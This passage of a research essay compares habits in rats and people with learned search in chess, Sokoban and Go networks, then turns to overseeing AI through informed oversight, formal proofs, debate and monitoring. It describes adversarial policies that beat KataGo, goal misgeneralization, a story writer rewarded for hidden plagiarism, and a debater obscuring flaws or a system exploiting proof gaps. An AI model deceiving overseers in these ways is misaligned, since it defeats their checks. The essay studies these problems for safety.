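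These failures support the escape claim, since an agent often lacks the resources to work out the right exit values for every context. They give little support to the conflict claim, because the robot at the near door does nothing to keep its exit values and will use new ones on its next trip. The case would be different if the subprocess could edit its exit values and scored its plans by the edited values. Its best plan might then be to raise them, after which changes to the goal might no longer affect what it did.

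## What habits in animals and people show

The two-door robot keeps using the near door because its exit values don't reflect where the goal is. Animals also act on stored values that can go out of date. Psychologists can test for this by changing what an animal wants and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

### A lever and a spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. The foods were sugar and grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned, and for the control group it was the free food.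 When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it produced no food.

Withholding food during the test kept the rats from learning then that pressing the lever now produced a food they disliked. The control group ruled out the possibility that illness just made rats less active. In two versions of the experiment, rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. The first group had never pressed the lever and received a food they disliked, so they must have combined the knowledge that pressing brought this food with the fact that they no longer wanted it. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

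In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less once the food became unwanted. Rats trained for longer, with 500 presses, pressed as often as rats whose food was still good, although a rat in this state will refuse the pellet if offered it. Researchers in this field call behaviour *goal-directed* if it changes with the current value of its outcome, and *habitual* if it doesn't.

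Whether a rat's pressing is goal-directed depends on the reward schedule as well as on practice. Earlier attempts at the experiment had all failed to find goal-directed pressing, and Perez and Dickinson attribute this to their interval schedules, where food becomes available only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, where every press has the same chance of producing food. If one press in ten produces food, a rat that speeds up from 20 presses a minute to 40 doubles its food from two pellets a minute to four. If a pellet instead becomes available every 30 seconds on average, the same increase in pressing raises its food only from about 1.8 pellets a minute to 1.9. Perez and Dickinson argue that rats learn what pressing does from how the amount of food changes with their rate of pressing, so interval training teaches them little about the effect of pressing.

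In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched ratio and interval schedules, first for the chance of food per press and then for the rate of food. Both times, only the ratio-trained rats pressed less for a food they no longer wanted. Having a choice also helps rats stay goal-directed. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained on interval schedules did so when they had two levers for two foods, but not when they had a single lever.

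### Two ways to value a lever

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained such results by supposing that the brain has two ways to estimate what an action is worth. One is a tree search, like the chess program's lookahead. When the rat chooses, it works through what it has learned: pressing the lever delivers food to a tray, going to the tray gets the food, and the food is good. The other is a cache, which stores one number for each action in each situation, based on how much reward has tended to follow. The number for pressing does not record which food the reward was.

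Suppose the food has a value of 1, and both methods assign a press the same value. If illness lowers the food's value to 0, the tree search gives 0 the next time the rat considers pressing, while the cached value is still 1. When the rat then finds a disgusting pellet in the tray, the cached value of going to the tray falls first. The cached value of pressing falls only on a later trial, because caching updates each action's value from the stored value of the next action.

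Either of the two systems can apparently control lever pressing without the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay goal-directed even after long training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex press out of habit even after moderate training.

Daw and colleagues proposed that for each action the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Early in training this is the tree search's, because every new experience immediately affects its estimates for all the earlier steps, while the cache's estimates for those steps update slowly. With practice the cache's estimates become more reliable, but the tree search still makes small errors at each step it works through, which looking up a stored number avoids. After long training the cache therefore controls the lever press, which is two steps from the food, while the tree search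 still controls going to the tray, which is one step away. Rats do seem to go on adjusting their visits to the tray after long training, though there is less evidence for this. With two levers and two foods, a rat has less experience of each action, so the cache stays uncertain and the tree search keeps control.

The simulations reproduced this pattern, but they relied on an assumed amount of error per search step and were designed to match the direction of the rat results rather than their size.

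### When planning is worth the time

Daw and colleagues treated planning as a source of error, while Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray's *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) focuses mainly on the time it takes. In this model, an animal plans only if it expects the improvement in its choice to be worth more than the reward it could have collected in the meantime. This rule applies the value of computation.

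Suppose a rat collects six pellets a minute, so that planning for two seconds loses it 0.2 of a pellet. Early in training, when its stored values are rough, planning might improve its choice by 0.5 of a pellet on average, so it should plan. After hundreds of lever presses, the expected improvement might be only 0.05, so it should press without planning. But the rat estimates this improvement from its stored values, which don't change when the food is spoiled somewhere else, so the estimate gives it no reason to plan when planning would help most.

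Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. Participants could earn rewards by planning or by repeating choices that had been rewarded before. Larger rewards led people to plan more in a task where planning improved their choices, but not in a task where it gave no advantage. People seem to treat planning as effortful, and to do more of it when they can gain more by it.

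### Five attempts to train habits into people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that long practice turns actions into habits in people, as it does in rats. They had 31 people press keys for snacks in a brain scanner, then let them eat one snack until they no longer found it pleasant. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while people with three days kept pressing.

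The effect has been very hard to replicate. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, describes five experiments designed to find it, the last two of them close copies of the original.

| What people worked for | People | Shortest training | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal |
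| Coins worth points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to one wrist or the other. The experimenter then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. People cut their responses on that side by 74% on average and on the other side by 2%. Longer training made no reliable difference. In the coin experiment, people learned that a "stock market crash" had turned some coins into losses. They held back about equally well whether they had practised the signals for one day or three.

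In the New York experiment, people even tended to adjust more after longer training. The gap between pressing for the wanted snack and for the unwanted one widened by 0.66 presses a second after one day of training and by 0.84 after three. The noise experiment was less clear, because people with 48 trials per signal adjusted somewhat less than people with 4, but people with 96 did not. In the other three experiments that followed the shock experiment, the results were about four times as likely if the length of training made no difference as if it did.

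De Wit and colleagues caution that these failures may have occurred because three days was too short, since a diary study found that people take 66 days on average to form a new habit. In all five experiments, people also made some responses for things they no longer wanted, though practice didn't reliably increase those responses.

Alternatively, people may form habits in the laboratory but override them. In an earlier shock experiment, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder adjusted less than other people, but only after long training. De Wit and colleagues suggest that both groups may have acquired habits that only the healthy group could hold back. The outcome-devaluation test can't settle this, because a strong habit and weak planning produce the same behaviour. There is some evidence from everyday life that habits can outlast their purpose. People with a strong habit of eating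 popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

### Did they still want the snacks?

Two other groups tried to repeat Tricomi's result. Pool and colleagues ran the experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues ran it in a scanner, as in the original. Both found that people adjusted to about the same degree after one day of training as after three. But most people hardly adjusted after either amount of training, and both groups concluded that the task creates habits within a day, so more practice could have little effect.

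Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues think many of these people still wanted the food (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026). Some may have pressed to get more chocolate for later, and others may have stopped eating before they were full for fear of looking greedy. The researchers also doubt that habits reach full strength in a day, since an animal that formed habits so fast would get stuck with bad ones whenever conditions changed.

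To test their explanation, they replaced the snacks with money and then turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of the students with three days of training, 40 out of 52 adjusted strongly, compared with 31 out of 55 with one day. Most of the rest adjusted somewhat. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the task makes most people habitual in a day. They are only weak evidence that training has no effect on how much people adjust, because they were just 1.6 times as likely if it has no effect as if it has one.

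Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the two earlier groups. In all three datasets, people whose liking for the devalued reward had fallen less relative to the other reward tended to adjust less. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.32, so failed devaluation probably explains some of the persistence but not all of it.

Researchers have also looked for habits with the contingency-degradation test, in which the reward stays attractive but responding now prevents it from arriving. A goal-directed person should therefore stop responding. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test doesn't reveal the expected habits either.

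### Six-tenths of a second

Habits are easier to detect in people when they have little time to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press a different key for each of four signals. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the signals. When people had very little time to respond, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. With more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

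The old response was apparently still available, and people could suppress it if they had time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite a related experiment in which people with long practice gave the new answers correctly but needed more time than people with short practice.

These results support the escape claim fairly directly, since a learned response departs from the goal and the person lacks the time to correct it. But this happens only when the response is well practised, something has changed, and the person has to answer in a fraction of a second. In Hardwick's experiment, people's goal of answering correctly also stayed the same, and only the correct keys changed.

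Even under that pressure, a goal can change how much a habit affects people's choices. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, from 2026, gave people 600 milliseconds to respond and fitted mathematical models to their choices. In one of these models, at least half the participants adjusted the influence of a practised sequence of movements according to whether it fitted their goal. Motivation may help too. In the simulations in *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference*, strong habits that conflicted with the task led to quick, inaccurate answers when motivation was low, but did little harm when it was high. This agrees with what Kool and colleagues found in real people.

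The rats had time to reconsider, because nothing hurried them, but they seem to have lacked a reason to. In another experiment, the pressing of rats with long training became goal-directed again after a single session in which it unexpectedly produced a different food. They could still plan, so their persistence didn't come from a lasting inability to correct the habit. But an animal that reconsidered every habit in case something had changed would lose most of the time its habits saved. The escape claim therefore holds for these rats only if checking often enough to catch the change would have taken more effort than it was worth, which the experiments didn't measure.

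### Stale values and rival goals

A habit can defeat a goal without having one of its own. The rat in Adams's experiment presses a lever for food it would refuse, and gets nothing for its effort. In Daw and colleagues' model, the cache and the tree search both estimate the chance of getting a valued reward, and neither benefits from being in control. In Alonso and colleagues' model, by contrast, each brain system is greedy and maximizes only its performance on its own task. Psychologists often say that habits and planning compete, but on Daw's account they compete only in the sense that their estimates can disagree.

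Outcome devaluation experiments change the value of one outcome and count any response that persists as habitual, so they could miss another goal that sustains the response. In an experiment with smokers, people who had just smoked their fill went on responding for cigarettes. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues explain that the smokers knew their satiety would pass and wanted cigarettes for later. Their behaviour looked like a habit but served a goal that the experimenters hadn't changed.

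One way to tell whether a response is a habit or serves another goal is to change that goal as well. If smokers stopped responding when they couldn't keep the cigarettes, that would suggest they had been saving them for later, whereas a habit should continue either way. Research on other rewards points toward saving, since people cut back less on responding for a reward that has become less appealing if they can take it home. A habit with its own goal should also change when that goal is affected, and none of these experiments found a habit that did.

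## What trained neural networks show

Researchers can only infer from a rat's behaviour whether it is planning or pressing a lever out of habit. With a neural network, they can record every number it computes, change some of them, and see whether its choices change. This lets them look directly for learned search and check whether a learned part still serves the larger system's goal.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

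The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an explicit search. The network gives each legal move a probability, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which lines to explore. Programmers wrote the search, but they trained the network only to predict which moves a search would favour. Even without the search, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

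In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network relies on quick rules about the current position or works out future moves. They switched off the search and collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a black pawn must take it, then checkmates with a rook on h4.

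If the network looks ahead, it should already be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that spoiled the winning move. They ran the network on both boards and copied the numbers for one square from the altered board into the run on the original. When they did this for the square where White's second move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell, on average by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the landing square of the first move also mattered, as expected. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle would have lowered 50% only to about 37%.

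The network passes information between squares through about 1.5 million numbers that set how much each square draws on every other. One of these numbers often lets information pass from the square where White's second move would land to the square where the first would land. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero lowered the odds of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier that read the network's internal numbers also predicted where White's second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

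Jenner and colleagues chose positions that were likely to need look-ahead and followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, although the seventh was faint. In positions with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other. The effects varied widely with the type of position, so the network probably doesn't apply the same procedure to every position.

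Leela's look-ahead is evidence against the strongest version of Ivan Vendrov's argument that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search. Its network is a transformer that handles each position in a single pass, the kind of network where Vendrov thought search was least likely. But looking a few moves ahead in chess is much narrower than the general-purpose search that Wentworth described.

### Plans for pushing boxes

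In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have trained networks to play Sokoban without giving them a planning procedure. The only training signal was a small penalty for each step, a reward for each box on a target, and a larger reward for finishing the level.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict, from the activations of one such network, where the agent would later walk and which way it would push each box. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the network often revised a route before the agent acted on it.

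The researchers then tested whether these routes controlled what the agent did. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally chose the short route. When they changed numbers in the network's last layer to mark the long route as the plan, the agent walked it 98.8% of the time and pushed the box along it 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

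Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network and could predict over 90% of its box moves 50 steps in advance. Near the start of a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, though every step lowered its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they gave the network six extra steps of computation before it had to move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. In versions where standing still lost less reward than walking, the agent replaced many of the circles with waiting. It had apparently learned to give up some reward for more thinking time when the plan needed it, which is a simple kind of metareasoning.

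Having a plan doesn't prove that the network searched for it. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. It found no sign that the network gave each plan a value, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search.

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the mechanism and found something closer to search. The network stores routes as signals for pushing a box in a particular direction from a particular square. It extends them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can form. If two routes conflict at a square, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker. When the researchers erased the stored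 values of the 59 groups of signals that carry routes, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by only 10.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that mesa-optimizers which act in a world of their own exist, and that the internal values of the agent they studied differ harmlessly from its reward. The reward includes a penalty for every step, but the strength of a route doesn't depend on its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

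The evidence for search is now fairly strong, but the evidence for a separate objective is weaker, because the same signals represent both the routes and how good they are. It is debatable whether these signals count as an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

Both networks are clear examples of delegation. The reward shaped the Sokoban network during training, but nothing checks its planning steps against that reward during play. Training can therefore produce a planner whose steps no goal directly governs, though this doesn't prove the delegation claim, which says that an agent has to work this way.

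### A mate found and then discarded

A network can also find the right answer through look-ahead and then choose something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

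The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on them. But 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

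They then checked whether the training target was wrong. The network learns to match the results of a search, so they ran that search on the same puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1% of its effort into the correct move, so training would have taught the network the right answer if these positions had come up. They probably never did, and a caution that works well in ordinary games carried over to positions where it was a mistake.

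The full engine can correct the mistake by searching more, just as extra thought catches the error in the bat-and-ball shortcut, so this result supports the escape claim only when the engine is short of time. The network's final layer delays that correction on these puzzles but helps on puzzles where the network's first choice is already right.

### A ring of stones

Extra search helped much less in Go, where players capture a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, searches ahead using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

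Their first adversary tricked KataGo's network, playing without search, into passing too early. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new one let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It lost to amateur players, so it wasn't good at Go in general. But it beat the original KataGo, without the added rule, in most games even when KataGo searched for a very long time:

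| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on good home equipment. This roughly 2,400-fold increase in search reduced the adversary's share of wins by only a quarter.

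In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. The search probably helped so little because it uses the network to evaluate the positions at the end of each line. If the network misevaluates all of them, searching more positions doesn't help until the search reaches the capture. Shannon's piece counter fails in the same way when a mate lies just beyond its search.

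The mistake was simple enough for people to exploit. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be sure to beat anyone.

### Repairs that new adversaries got around

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions a move. But after about 50% more training, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move.

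In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would last. They started with a KataGo network from May 2024 that had trained on attack positions for much longer. A new adversary still won 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

The researchers also trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers in most games, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at the same level of search. They then replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer. An adversary adapted to that program won 78% of games. The researchers suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against copies of itself.

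The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the final defender, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions a move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Still, Tseng and colleagues found that new attacks usually took much less computing than the defences they beat, and that most of the reliable ones were variations on the ring, which amateur players can easily defend against.

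This is the best evidence from trained networks for the escape claim. A learned component misjudges a type of position, and the program using it can't correct the mistake with any practical amount of extra computation. The error may be rare in ordinary games, but an opponent can steer the program into it every time. A better training method might remove the error, so the results don't prove that every learned evaluator must have such a weakness.

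These results don't support the conflict claim. KataGo's evaluator gains nothing from its error, and its judgement of a ring doesn't depend on whom it helps. Only the adversary, which is outside the program, selects moves for their effect on KataGo.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded them only for collecting it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

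These agents could still play competently, but they no longer did what the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. As with the red doors, running to the end and going for the coin had earned the same reward during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result that if training can't distinguish two substantially different goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new conditions.

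More varied training reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in more of the training levels, agents ran past it less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin after practising on levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any information about rewards there.

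*Institutional AI* (2026) describes two similar failures. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. When the language model Gopher evaluated expressions, it output questions to get any missing numbers, and it output an unnecessary question even when no numbers were missing.

It is less clear that the CoinRun agents have goals in the sense that matters for mesa-optimization. An agent could produce the same behaviour by running right and jumping over obstacles, without comparing any plans. Researchers inferred those goals from how the agents behaved, whereas the Sokoban studies found a plan inside the network and changed behaviour by editing it.

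### Useless keys and unfamiliar settings

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but its presence still systematically affected the agent's behaviour.

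Getting the key is a subgoal, like getting cocoa for a cake, and the agent should have stopped pursuing it once there was no door to open. Perhaps the agent had learned from its training text that keys in games are usually worth having. In that case, it resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. This supports the escape claim only weakly, because the agent might have ignored the key if it had reasoned for longer. It isn't evidence of conflict, since nothing suggests the agent was protecting its interest in keys.

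*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined whether people can predict such failures from the way an agent was trained. It compared agents from more than 100 training pipelines, testing each in over 250 environments unlike those used in training. Developers of the largest AI systems also train them in several stages, some meant to shape behaviour in many settings at once, so this study models their problem more closely than a study of a single agent in one game.

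### Where the evidence stops

The CoinRun agents are the nearest thing here to Christiano's upstream daemons, since running right led them to the coin in training. Like the cleaning robot that vacuums up a plant's soil, they visibly failed as soon as someone tested them in a new setting. They did nothing to prevent further training from changing them, but they couldn't have, because an agent in CoinRun has no information that it is in training or that anyone might alter it. The same is true of the chess, Go and Sokoban networks, so their failure to resist correction says little about systems that do have this information. Language models can get it from their training text, which makes them a better place to look for downstream daemons.

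All these networks also got their habits, evaluators and plans from training, so they can't settle Taylor's question about the other route, in which an agent sets a reasoner running to learn something it can't find out with fewer resources. KataGo's search calls its network repeatedly, but the network only evaluates positions and has no plan of its own to advance. A closer test would use an AI agent that hands part of its task to another capable agent and can't fully check the answer.

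## What follows for people who oversee goal-directed AI systems

Someone who asks an AI system to write a program is in much the same position as an agent that relies on a subprocess. Following the system's every step would take longer than doing the work, so the person governs the system indirectly by choosing it, limiting its time and tools, and checking the program it returns. Developers do the same on a larger scale when they train a model and decide which version to release.

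Overseeing an AI system differs in one important way from an agent overseeing its own subprocesses. An agent may be able to read or rewrite its own parts. For example, a robot could look up the exit values its planner is using and replace them before the next trip. Someone using an AI system through a chat window can't read or rewrite the system's parts. Its developers can read and change any number in the network, but they can't yet reliably work out what a large model is computing.

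An AI system may also have more information than its overseer. A language model may be better at the task than the person who set it, and it has learned from a great deal of text about people, training and tests, whereas a chess program's piece counter has no information about the program that uses it.

### Judging work by a better-informed producer

Suppose developers train a system to write stories using an overseer's ratings. The system has learned from millions of books and can copy a good story from an obscure one. The overseer hasn't read that book, and finding it would take far longer than copying from it did. If an original story gets a 7 and the copy gets a 9, training favours copying, even though the overseer would have given the copy a 0 if they had seen the source.

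Christiano, who also used plagiarism as an example, called this the informed oversight problem. To judge an output safely, the overseer must know whatever the producer knew about its quality. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states this more exactly. An agent A produces an action y, whose true worth to the overseer B is U(y), and receives the reward B(y). As far as A can tell, maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing the true worth if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, this means that A has no information that would let it predict where B's ratings are too high or too low. This condition is hard to meet even if B is smarter than A, because B may still not have read the book A copied from.

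This can go wrong even if the story writer has no goal of its own, because training reinforces whatever gets high ratings. The overseer also doesn't need to understand everything the system does. Someone who fits a line to data with a standard formula couldn't have found the best line by eye, but the formula probably contains no knowledge about the data that they lack.

One attempted solution in *Informed oversight* is to let the overseer see the producer's thinking as well as its action. The overseer could then use everything the producer knew, but only if it understood something about how the producer thinks, which is hard when the producer is a large neural network.

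Christiano also raised the possibility of adding a bonus to the overseer's rating for how informatively the agent explains its action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this can fail when a good explanation would lower the rating. If a full explanation of a story earns a bonus of 1, an original story with an explanation might score 8, including the bonus, and a copied story with a confession might score 1, while a copy without an explanation scores 9. A bonus of 3 would be enough in this example, because the original would then score 10. But the designer has to set the bonus without knowing how much the system can gain from the overseer's ignorance.

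### When checking is cheaper than producing

Some outputs are easy to judge without knowing what the producer knew. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, regardless of who found the factors or why. The agent in Taylor's rocket model could check its design just as easily, but it had no better design to switch to.

Machine-checked proof does the same for software. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that programmers can write a formal specification of what code should do and then prove that the code always does it, even in odd cases that nobody thought to test. A program checks each step of the proof and rejects any faulty one, whatever produced it, so the search for the proof can use any heuristic or learned model.

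Finding such proofs used to take years of expert work. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Lucas, Lynch and colleagues describe a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. While doing this, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

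The proofs cover 239 entry points for fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to find any that make it fail. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof concerns whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test them all.

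A program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer, so these proofs establish only part of what a user wants. Even a simple task's specification can easily leave something out. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Also requiring the output to contain exactly the items in the input rules this out. Nobody has written a comparable specification for giving good medical advice.

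A proof also guarantees nothing about software outside its scope. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a version of zlib, a compression library, that was verified in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Fuzz testing still exposed a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the memory set aside for some data) in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a whole Linux process running a compiled program, so it doesn't have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs.

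Gaps like these are more dangerous if the system that searches for programs has aims of its own. A search without such aims may leave a flaw in the gap by accident, but one that selected its outputs for their effects could use the gap to further its aims, and the checker would still accept the proof.

### Arguments too long to check

For work without a complete specification, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. In recursive debate, one debater breaks its answer into subclaims, the other disputes one of them, and they repeat this with the disputed claim until it is simple enough for a person to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. Their dispute might narrow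 to which version of a library is in use, and the judge can look that up without reading the rest of the change.

A dishonest debater can defeat this by breaking an easy question into subclaims that are too hard to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. The debater claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it isn't, but the test doesn't find the factors, and no known method finds them quickly. So the opponent knows that at least one subclaim is false but has to guess which. If one subclaim in ten is false in each of six rounds, guessing leads to the flaw once in a million debates. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that obfuscated arguments also arose in experiments.

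In the new version of debate, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. After several rounds like this, a person judges the last claim.

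The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it names the direction of that error correctly, and loses if it names the wrong direction. Before the last round, an error is a mismatch between the estimator's probabilities in one round and those in the next. The estimator's score is the opposite of the prover's.

Suppose one subclaim in ten is false, neither side knows which, and a person will judge whichever one the prover picks. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten:

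0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

On average, the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw. An honest prover that knows its subclaims are true can gain whenever the estimator gives them low probabilities.

The guarantee depends on a number ρ, which measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. Errors in two of those eight would remove the majority. If there are always two such errors, equally likely to fall on any of the eight, each study has a one in four chance of being wrong. The majority always disappears, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100.

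With d rounds of breaking claims down, an honest prover that knows the answers and has an argument with sensitivity ρ will usually face questions on which it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

P(the prover is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can make smaller by computing more. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. But training needs around ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. With three rounds, this is 64 for the drug studies and a million for the proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proof. The method rejects correct arguments that are too sensitive, which makes it less useful but doesn't let false ones through.

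The estimator may need far more computing power than the prover. The bound on its size grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of over a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice. They therefore prove that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training would find it. They also corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The corrected guarantee concerns average incentives and does not ensure a correct verdict on every question. It also relies on sound human judgements in the last round. They leave experiments with language models to later work.

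### What written reasoning reveals

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers often use one AI agent to monitor another agent's actions and chain of thought. When they do, nobody fully supervises the monitor's own thinking either.

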